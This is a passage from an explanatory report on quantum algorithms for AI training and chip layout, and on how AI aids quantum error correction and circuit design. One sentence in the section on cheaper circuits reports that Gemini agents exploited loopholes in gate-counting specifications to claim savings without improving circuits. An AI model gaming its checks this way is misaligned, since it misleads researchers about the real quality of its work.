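Searching for a network structure is also difficult because developers usually have to train a network to judge it. Grover search runs its test on a combination of all the candidates, so the whole training run would have to be a quantum circuit. By Hoefler and colleagues' estimates, an A100 performs 195 trillion 16-bit operations a second and their future quantum computer about 10,500. A training run that takes the A100 one second would therefore take the quantum computer almost 600 years, and Grover search would repeat it in every round. The quantum computer's 10,000 logical qubits could also store at most 625 weights of 16 bits each, with no room left for the calculation.

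The circuit would also have to include the training data. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* that a small sample of the data might be enough. They add that the test must give the same score every time, because Grover search easily fails when scores are random. Training normally starts with random weights and uses the examples in a random order. A developer could fix both in advance, but the search might then pick a network that scored well only because of those particular random choices.

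Searches for good networks are also far too small to benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Grover search would help only once there were about 10²⁴ candidates, while the largest search over training settings they know of tried several hundred. Developers also don't usually need the single best candidate. If one network in a thousand is good enough, random search finds one after about 1,000 trials and Grover search after about 25 rounds. That is 40 times fewer, but each round takes billions of times as long as a random-search trial.

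*Quantum-Enhanced Weight Optimization for Neural Networks Using Grover's Algorithm* (2025) proposes using the search to choose a network's weights directly, which means searching many more candidates. A network with just 1,000 weights that can each be 0 or 1 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so an exhaustive Grover search would take about 10¹⁵⁰ rounds. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it doesn't test settings blindly.

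Chip layouts are easier to score, but the commercial software that evaluates them properly would be extremely slow as a quantum circuit. A quantum computer would therefore have to optimise a simple score like AlphaChip's, which only imperfectly predicts the quality of the finished chip.

### QAOA and the best reply to the pessimists

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) is meant to improve on Grover search by using the scores of all candidates, rather than only whether each one passes a test. Each round first shifts the phase of every candidate by an angle proportional to its score, then lets amplitude flow between similar candidates. If an ordinary computer chooses the angles well, the amplitudes of good candidates reinforce one another over many rounds and those of bad ones tend to cancel.

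The proven results on QAOA are mixed. According to Eisert and Preskill, it is hard for an ordinary computer to simulate directly, and a single round provably beats ordinary algorithms on some highly symmetrical problems. But if the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, QAOA has no growing advantage on a large class of problems in which each variable appears in few constraints.

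*Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to the case against quantum optimisation. The researchers, at the bank JPMorganChase, combined QAOA with a generalised form of Grover search. They applied this method to random 8-SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving eight variables. The running time of the best ordinary program they found doubles with about every six extra variables. With 623 rounds of QAOA, the quantum method's running time would double with about every 23, a roughly quartic speedup.

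The researchers estimated that a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits would overtake the ordinary program at 179 variables, where a run would take 15 hours. The ordinary program had only 46 processor cores, because they limited it to the electricity that the quantum computer would use for decoding. With optimistic improvements in hardware and error correction, the run time at the crossover fell to three hours on 9 million qubits, even against a supercomputer with 725,760 cores. Without those improvements, a rough extrapolation from their figures suggests that the crossover against a million cores would come at about 300 variables and take three weeks, if the cores could share the work perfectly.

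So an error-corrected quantum computer could plausibly beat ordinary computers at some optimisation problems. This is consistent with Babbush and colleagues, who also found quartic speedups promising. But the size of the speedup depends on how quickly QAOA improves with more rounds, which the researchers inferred from a pattern in numerical results and haven't proved. Random 8-SAT is also very different from chip design, and nobody has shown that QAOA has a quartic speedup for chip layouts, where ordinary programs can use the geometry.

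### Decoded quantum interferometry

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) can have a much larger advantage, but only on problems with a special structure. In *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, Jordan, Shutty and colleagues (2024) consider problems where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Their method gives each candidate solution an amplitude that is a polynomial in the number of constraints it satisfies, so that a measurement is more likely to find a good candidate. A polynomial of higher degree favours good candidates more strongly, but to prepare it the quantum computer has to correct more errors in a code derived from the constraints, much as a phone corrects errors in a signal.

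This decoding is easy for some codes, including those that arise in optimal polynomial intersection, where the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree whose values fall into as many of the allowed sets as possible. Jordan and colleagues prove that DQI satisfies about 72% of the constraints in one version of the problem, compared with 55% for the best fast method they know for ordinary computers. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025) estimates that a quantum computer with 800,000 physical qubits could take about six hours to solve a case that would take an ordinary computer more than 10²³ trials.

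It is harder to prove that no ordinary algorithm could catch up. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related problem, in which an algorithm can learn about the constraints only by asking whether particular values are allowed. In one case DQI satisfies about 86% of the constraints on average, while any ordinary algorithm that asks a reasonable number of questions is very unlikely to get much above 65%. It remains unproven for the original problem, where the constraints are given as explicit lists.

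DQI does less well without this algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues estimated that it would satisfy 83% of a system of 50,000 random equations that they had adjusted to suit it. Simulated annealing took 73 hours on five processor cores to match that, but a program the researchers wrote specially for these equations satisfied 88% in seven minutes on one core. *No Quantum Advantage in Decoded Quantum Interferometry for MaxCut* (2025) rules out an advantage on MaxCut, a standard test problem that involves dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Chip layouts and network structures have no known algebraic structure of the kind DQI needs.

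### Quantum annealing

Quantum annealers avoid the slowness of error correction by not correcting errors at all. The best-known ones, made by the company D-Wave, have thousands of qubits and can complete a run in microseconds. The user has to express the problem as an energy to minimise,

Σ *h*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

where each *x* is 0 or 1 and the user chooses the numbers *h* and *J*. The machine starts with every qubit in an equal combination of 0 and 1, then gradually turns off the field that holds them there and turns on the problem's energy. Physicists have proved that an isolated machine ends in the lowest-energy state if it changes slowly enough. But "slowly enough" can mean a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and real annealers are noisy. Users therefore run them many times and keep the best result.

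Researchers use experiments to test whether annealers are faster than ordinary computers, often on spin glasses, which are networks of tiny magnets that push one another to point in conflicting directions. *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization* (2025) compared a D-Wave machine with an ordinary program on one GPU, using three-dimensional spin glasses, and described slower growth in running time as a possible goal for future annealers. *Pushing the Boundary of Quantum Advantage in Hard Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) found that ordinary algorithms matched or beat the annealer on such problems. These problems suit an annealer because each magnet interacts only with its neighbours.

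A win for a quantum annealer might also not be due to quantum effects. *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing* (2026) points out that an annealer is both a quantum device and a machine built for one type of problem, so a non-quantum machine built for the same purpose might do as well.

### Experiments on networks and chips

None of the recent experiments on AI models or chips showed a quantum method beating the best ordinary one. In the most encouraging result on training, *How to Train Your Dragon* (Zhang and Kamenev, 2025) used a D-Wave annealer to train a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 160 qubits as its other units. For each training image, the annealer found 20 low-energy states, many of which represented wrong digits. An ordinary computer then adjusted the weights to make the wrong states less favourable.

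The error rate fell in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, where *n* is the number of passes through the training images, compared with 1/*n*^0.78 for standard training of a network of the same shape. Zhang and Kamenev estimate that standard training would typically need three to four times the resources. But they compared the number of passes, not time, and each pass on the annealer took many runs per image. They trained on only 1,000 images, and the network they examined in detail reached 92% accuracy on 100 test images. Ordinary networks trained on the full collection have long exceeded 99%.

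Training larger networks is also difficult to express in the form an annealer needs. *Layer-wise QUBO-Based Training of CNN Classifiers for Quantum Annealing* (2026) explains that the usual measure of error doesn't fit the energy formula, and that its curvature changes at every step. An ordinary computer therefore has to prepare a new problem for the annealer each time, which takes up some of the time the annealer might save. *From Quantum Annealing to Alloy Discovery* (2025) uses a D-Wave machine for a smaller task, selecting units within one layer of a network. It compares the machine with simulated annealing on an ordinary computer, using the same number of runs, so even a better result would not show that the annealer was faster than the best ordinary method.

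The number of available qubits severely limits the use of quantum annealers for chip placement. The simplest encoding uses one qubit for each combination of component and position, so placing 300 macros on a grid of 1,000 cells takes 300,000 qubits, while the largest annealers have fewer than 10,000. Gerlach, Emmanouilidis and colleagues (2023), in *FPGA-Placement via Quantum Annealing*, worked within this limit by splitting the placement of blocks on an FPGA into smaller problems. They concluded that a D-Wave machine could handle FPGAs of realistic size, which is a weaker claim than saying it could beat standard placement software.

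Friedewald, Shiri Sichani and Shyu (2026), in *Exact Diagonal Completion on Reachable Subspaces*, tried QAOA instead. They found a way to calculate distances between components with fewer quantum gates, but the saving depended heavily on the software that built the circuit. They simulated an error-free quantum computer on an ordinary one and used it to place between four and six cells. Ordinary search found better layouts. Standard chip-design software could route the wires in all 72 of the QAOA placements they tested with it, each of four cells within a larger design. This shows that quantum placements can fit into the normal design process, but the researchers do not claim an overall advantage. Four cells can occupy six positions in only 360 ways, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly, while a block of a TPU has millions of cells.

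## What AI contributes to building quantum computers

Quantum experiments on networks and chip layouts have been tiny because quantum computers are still small and make many errors. AI is helping engineers build better ones, mainly by improving the work done on ordinary computers. In 2026 language models found a much more compact error-correcting code and quantum circuits that need far fewer resources. AI has done less to improve the qubits themselves. The machines that companies plan for 2029 will be too small for most of the calculations that might help AI.

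### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Some of the lowest logical error rates so far come from Helios, a trapped-ion computer with about 100 qubits. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit on it in a colour code, which needs fewer physical qubits than a surface code of the same distance:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical errors per round of checks |
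|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 5 | 37 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 7 | 73 | 1 in 200,000 |

Each step up in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold, compared with about twofold in the experiment on Google's superconducting processor that Eisert and Preskill describe. If the twelvefold reduction continued, a logical qubit at distance 13 would need 253 physical qubits and fail about three times in a billion rounds. The distance-7 figure is uncertain because it rests on three failures in 29,000 runs.

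Quantinuum (2026), which built Helios, describes the result as five errors in a million operations, but the test only stored a logical qubit. When the researchers computed with two logical qubits at distance 5, about 70 operations in a million failed. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, thinks speed is now the main constraint. At a millisecond per round, which is typical for trapped ions, a billion rounds would take almost 12 days.

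Other experiments have used more logical qubits but protected them less well. Infleqtion encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms with a code that can detect errors but not correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). An earlier experiment with 48 logical qubits also discarded runs in which it detected errors. Discarding runs doesn't work for long calculations. If 1% of runs fail at each step, only about four in 100,000 survive 1,000 steps. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran QAOA on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, but didn't show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning protected against errors at every step (Quantum.world, 2026, *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*). Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a calculation on 70 logical qubits, which would be larger than any of these if the researchers'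 own data confirm it.

IBM (2026) expects to deliver the first fault-tolerant system in 2029, and Quantinuum is also aiming for that year. IBM's machine, Starling, should run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. IBM says it is designing its next processor for 10,000 operations. Eisert and Preskill cite estimates that a broadly useful machine needs about a trillion, so Starling would be roughly halfway between that processor and a broadly useful machine on a logarithmic scale. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is testing whether any company can build a quantum computer worth more than it costs by 2033.

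### How a neural network finds errors

Google's *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing's biggest challenges* illustrates a surface code of distance 3, in which eight of the 17 qubits check the other nine, called data qubits. The decoder has to infer from the check results whether the logical qubit has flipped. If a check gives a different result from the round before, something probably went wrong nearby. An error on a data qubit often changes two neighbouring checks, while a misread measurement changes one check, which then changes back in the next round. The standard decoder, called matching, looks for the most likely way to pair up these changes. It is fast but can miss links between errors.

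A neural network learns such links from examples. Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, describe how Google's AlphaQubit 2 does this:

1. It keeps a list of numbers for each check, which summarises the check's history.
2. It updates every list when new measurements arrive.
3. It lets the lists exchange information across the whole code, using the attention operation found in language models.
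4. After the last round, it combines the lists into a probability that the logical qubit has flipped.

The researchers trained the network on many millions of simulated experiments with known answers. Before testing it on a real processor, they trained it further on measurements from that processor so it could learn the processor's particular faults.

The first AlphaQubit, from 2024, was accurate but slow. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that each step up in distance cut logical errors 2.18-fold with AlphaQubit and 2.04-fold with an improved form of matching. If that advantage held at every size, a large code could reach the same error rate with about a sixth fewer physical qubits. But AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds per round, and a superconducting processor produces new measurements every microsecond, so the decoder would fall steadily further behind.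 *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Real-Time Quantum Error Correction* (2025) reports that the computing it needed also grew with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance took 16 times as much.

A smaller version of AlphaQubit 2 decodes each round of measurements in less than a microsecond for surface codes up to distance 11 and colour codes up to distance 9. It was more accurate than the other decoders that could keep up with the measurements. It runs on Google's Trillium TPUs, and another AI system, AlphaChip, laid out parts of those chips. Useful machines will probably need larger codes. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) proposes splitting the measurements into overlapping windows so that several processors can share the work.

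A decoder must also return its results quickly as well as keep up, because some logical operations have to wait for them. AlphaQubit 2's results can arrive almost 500 microseconds late. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a much quicker system, which measured a superconducting processor, decoded the errors and applied corrections within 0.55 microseconds, but only at distance 3.

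For slower machines, neural networks may not be necessary. On Helios at distance 5, two neural decoders made 29 and 37 mistakes in 21,600 runs, while two conventional ones made 17 and 18. One of the conventional decoders was also fast enough to keep up with the machine. AI is more useful for colour codes on superconducting processors, because the fastest conventional decoder, Chromobius, is much less accurate and keeps up only at distance 3. NVIDIA claims that its neural decoder makes 348 times fewer logical errors than Chromobius in a large colour code, but Chromobius gives up a lot of accuracy for speed.

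### A code from a language model

A better code can save far more qubits than a better decoder. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutral-atom computer designed around codes that pack more than 1,000 logical qubits into one block. These codes require checks between distant qubits, which are difficult on a superconducting chip because each qubit usually connects only to its neighbours. In a neutral-atom computer, lasers can move the atoms next to each other.

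Many such codes are possible, and small changes can make a big difference. Xu picked a promising family, and Robert Huang, another member of the team, had language models search it using an evolutionary method like AlphaEvolve's. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) reports that the search found a code with about four atoms per logical qubit and a distance of 20 to 24, and a decoder for it. A leading earlier code had 12 physical qubits per logical qubit and a distance of 12. Neither count includes the extra qubits that perform the checks.

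Huang told *Time* that the team's key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse, and that without AI the researchers would probably have tried a few ideas and given up. The team spent months verifying what the AI had found. John Preskill, a co-author, said that people still drove the research by asking the right questions (Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*).

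The team estimates that a machine with 26,000 atoms as qubits could break a widely used form of encryption in about 10 days. A superconducting machine with a surface code would take only tens of minutes but need about half a million qubits. The new design also assumes that a round of checks takes one millisecond, while recent experiments with atoms took several. The machine would have to repeat these checks for days, and Mark Saffman, a physicist at Infleqtion, wants to see a smaller machine complete a million rounds first.

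### Cheaper circuits

Error-corrected quantum computers can perform some operations with little overhead, but a T gate requires a specially prepared state, and most useful algorithms need many T gates. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor-Quantum, which treats removing T gates from a circuit as a game. It represents the part of the circuit that needs T gates as a three-dimensional table of numbers. Each move subtracts a simple table that corresponds to one T gate, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor-Quantum beat earlier software on standard arithmetic circuits and roughly matched the best human designs for code-breaking and chemistry.

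Language models can also change the algorithm itself. The difficulty is checking the result, because an ordinary computer can't simulate most circuits with more than about 40 qubits. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, had teams of Gemini 4 agents write each circuit together with a mathematical proof that it works and how much it costs. A separate program checked every proof. The researchers measured cost as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates:

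| Calculation | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function, a common building block | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁵ | 290 times |
| How hydrogen fuel slows a particle in a fusion reaction | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

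In the fusion calculation, the agents found a way to use a law of physics that allows at most two electrons at any point. The old circuit had to allow for more than two, so it had to take smaller steps. The new one needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step uses 1.4 times as many T gates.

The 290-fold gain for arcsine is less impressive than it looks. The earlier method dates from 2018, and the agents made nearly all of the improvement with a restricted kind of circuit that ordinary computers can simulate. Proofs then allowed a further cut of 11%. The agents also exploited loopholes in the specifications, for example in how one counted gates, without improving the circuit, so the researchers had to revise the specifications.

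Other projects have found smaller savings. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) describes how more than 100 people, most without a background in quantum computing, used coding agents to remove about half of the gates of another resource-intensive type. They could test the results easily because the resource-intensive parts of the circuits mostly did ordinary arithmetic. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, reduced resource requirements by up to 73% in three problems that involved fitting simulations onto real devices. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve designed circuits for simulating molecules on today's uncorrected machines, with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised circuits.

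Even the improved simulations are far too large for the first fault-tolerant machines. The enzyme calculation needs about a billion T gates on several hundred logical qubits, while Starling should run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. The fusion calculation needs 500 runs of about 100 billion T gates each. At 40,000 operations a second, all the runs would take about 42 years, down from 380 before the improvements.

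### New algorithms and proofs

*When AI meets quantum information*, a July 2026 review, found that language models could build basic circuits but struggled with deeper reasoning about algorithms. Theorists have since described much larger contributions. Kramer and colleagues proved an advantage for decoded quantum interferometry, and the central strategy of their proof emerged from exchanges with GPT-5.6 Sol. They write that some of them had studied the question extensively before that model came out.

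In another case, researchers wanted to strengthen a proof that a quantum network can't quickly solve certain colouring problems, where neighbouring computers must choose different colours. GPT-6 found that the stronger claim was false, because a fast quantum algorithm exists. This result is the main finding of *Quantum Advantage for Distributed Symmetry Breaking* (2026), and the researchers checked many versions of it with proof software.

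AI can also weaken the case for quantum computers by finding better ordinary algorithms. For *Quantum Algorithms for OPI Variants Beyond Locality and Classical Decodability* (2026), researchers used GPT models to develop quantum algorithms, then spent weeks using the models to search for ordinary algorithms that would do as well. They found some improvements, but no ordinary algorithm that matched the quantum ones in every case. Such work can show sooner which quantum computers are worth building, but it doesn't make them easier to build.

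### Tuning, arranging atoms and designing devices

Qubits need careful tuning, and their best settings drift. In 2020 Hyungil Moon and colleagues used machine learning to tune quantum dots, tiny traps that can hold electrons as qubits. The program adjusted up to eight voltages in a median time of under 70 minutes, faster than the human experts they tested and about 180 times faster than random search. Long calculations can't stop for tuning, so in 2025 Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google had a reinforcement learning system adjust a processor while error correction was running, using failed error checks as its feedback. This made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable when the researchers deliberately disturbed the settings.

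In neutral-atom computers, atoms load into traps at random, which leaves many traps empty. Older methods fill the gaps by moving atoms one or a few at a time. In 2025 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China trained a neural network to calculate patterns of light that move all the atoms at once. They arranged 2,024 atoms in 60 milliseconds, and the time doesn't grow with the number of atoms.

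There is less evidence on device design. In 2021 Tim Menke and colleagues used automated search to design a superconducting circuit that links four qubits. In simulations, it had stronger coupling and better resistance to noise than an earlier proposal with a similar structure. A real device's performance also depends on the quality of its materials and manufacture.

### What AI can't remove by calculation

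AI removes an obstacle where the difficulty lies in searching or calculating, as in finding compact codes, decoding quickly, designing circuits, and doing tuning that people can't do quickly enough. The remaining errors are mostly physical. On Helios, operations between two ions contribute 43% of the total error in the researchers' model, and errors while ions wait or move contribute 36%.

Some ions also end up in states outside the two that represent 0 and 1. Quantinuum used lasers to return them to those two, which cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. The choice of decoder changed the rate by only about a factor of two. AI might suggest a laser sequence like this, but engineers would still have to install and test it.

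Superconducting machines need purer materials, more consistent manufacturing, and cooling for many more chips. IBM has joined two cooling modules into one cold space as a step towards linking hundreds of chips. Neutral-atom machines need faster measurements, more laser power, and a steady supply of atoms to replace lost ones. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have performed accurate operations on only a few hundred.

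No one seems to have published an estimate of how many years AI has saved. Dolev Bluvstein, a co-author of the neutral-atom design, told *Time* there was "no question" that AI had accelerated its development, but gave no figure. Cain and colleagues calculate that the number of qubits needed for code-breaking has fallen by a factor of 100,000 over two decades. At that rate, a further tenfold cut would take about four years. Their design needs about a tenth as many qubits as earlier ones with smaller codes. Four years is therefore a generous guess at how much time AI saved in theory, because people did much of the work.

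Shrinking a design doesn't necessarily mean the machine will be ready proportionally sooner. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA, another form of encryption, fell from a million to 10,000 in about a year. But a machine using 10,000 atoms as qubits would take about a century to do the calculation. In 2025, IBM set 2029 as the date for Starling, and it hasn't moved to an earlier date since.

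### From quantum simulation back to AI

Quantum computers probably won't speed up AI training or chip design directly for a long time, if ever. They could more plausibly help in the indirect way Tomašev and colleagues describe, by running simulations that supply training data for AI models of chemistry. The simulations might also help engineers find better materials for chips.

Quantum computers would supply little data at first. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 6,808 cat qubits, whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, could calculate the energy of FeMoco in 23.6 hours. FeMoco is the part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A machine that ran all year would produce about 370 such energies, while Open Molecules 2025, Meta's dataset for training chemistry models, contains more than 100 million calculations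 run on ordinary computers. The quantum results would therefore be most useful for correcting faster methods on the hardest molecules.

Better chip materials would take longer. If useful simulations begin in 2033, when DARPA's test period ends, and laboratories need two years to make and confirm a promising material, work on manufacturing could start in 2035. TSMC usually takes five to seven years for a new manufacturing process, so the new chips would arrive in large numbers between 2040 and 2042. If Starling could already run useful simulations in 2029, the chips might arrive as early as 2036, but the simulations that Shirobokov and colleagues improved are all too large for it.

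Each step on this route is physically plausible, but nobody has used a quantum computer to find a better material for AI chips, or estimated how much faster chips made from one would be. Eisert and Preskill expect the first applications to be mainly scientific, with wider economic benefits later. Ordinary computers can already simulate many materials well, and AI models trained on those simulations and on laboratory measurements are improving. These methods might find a better chip material before quantum computers are large enough to search for one.
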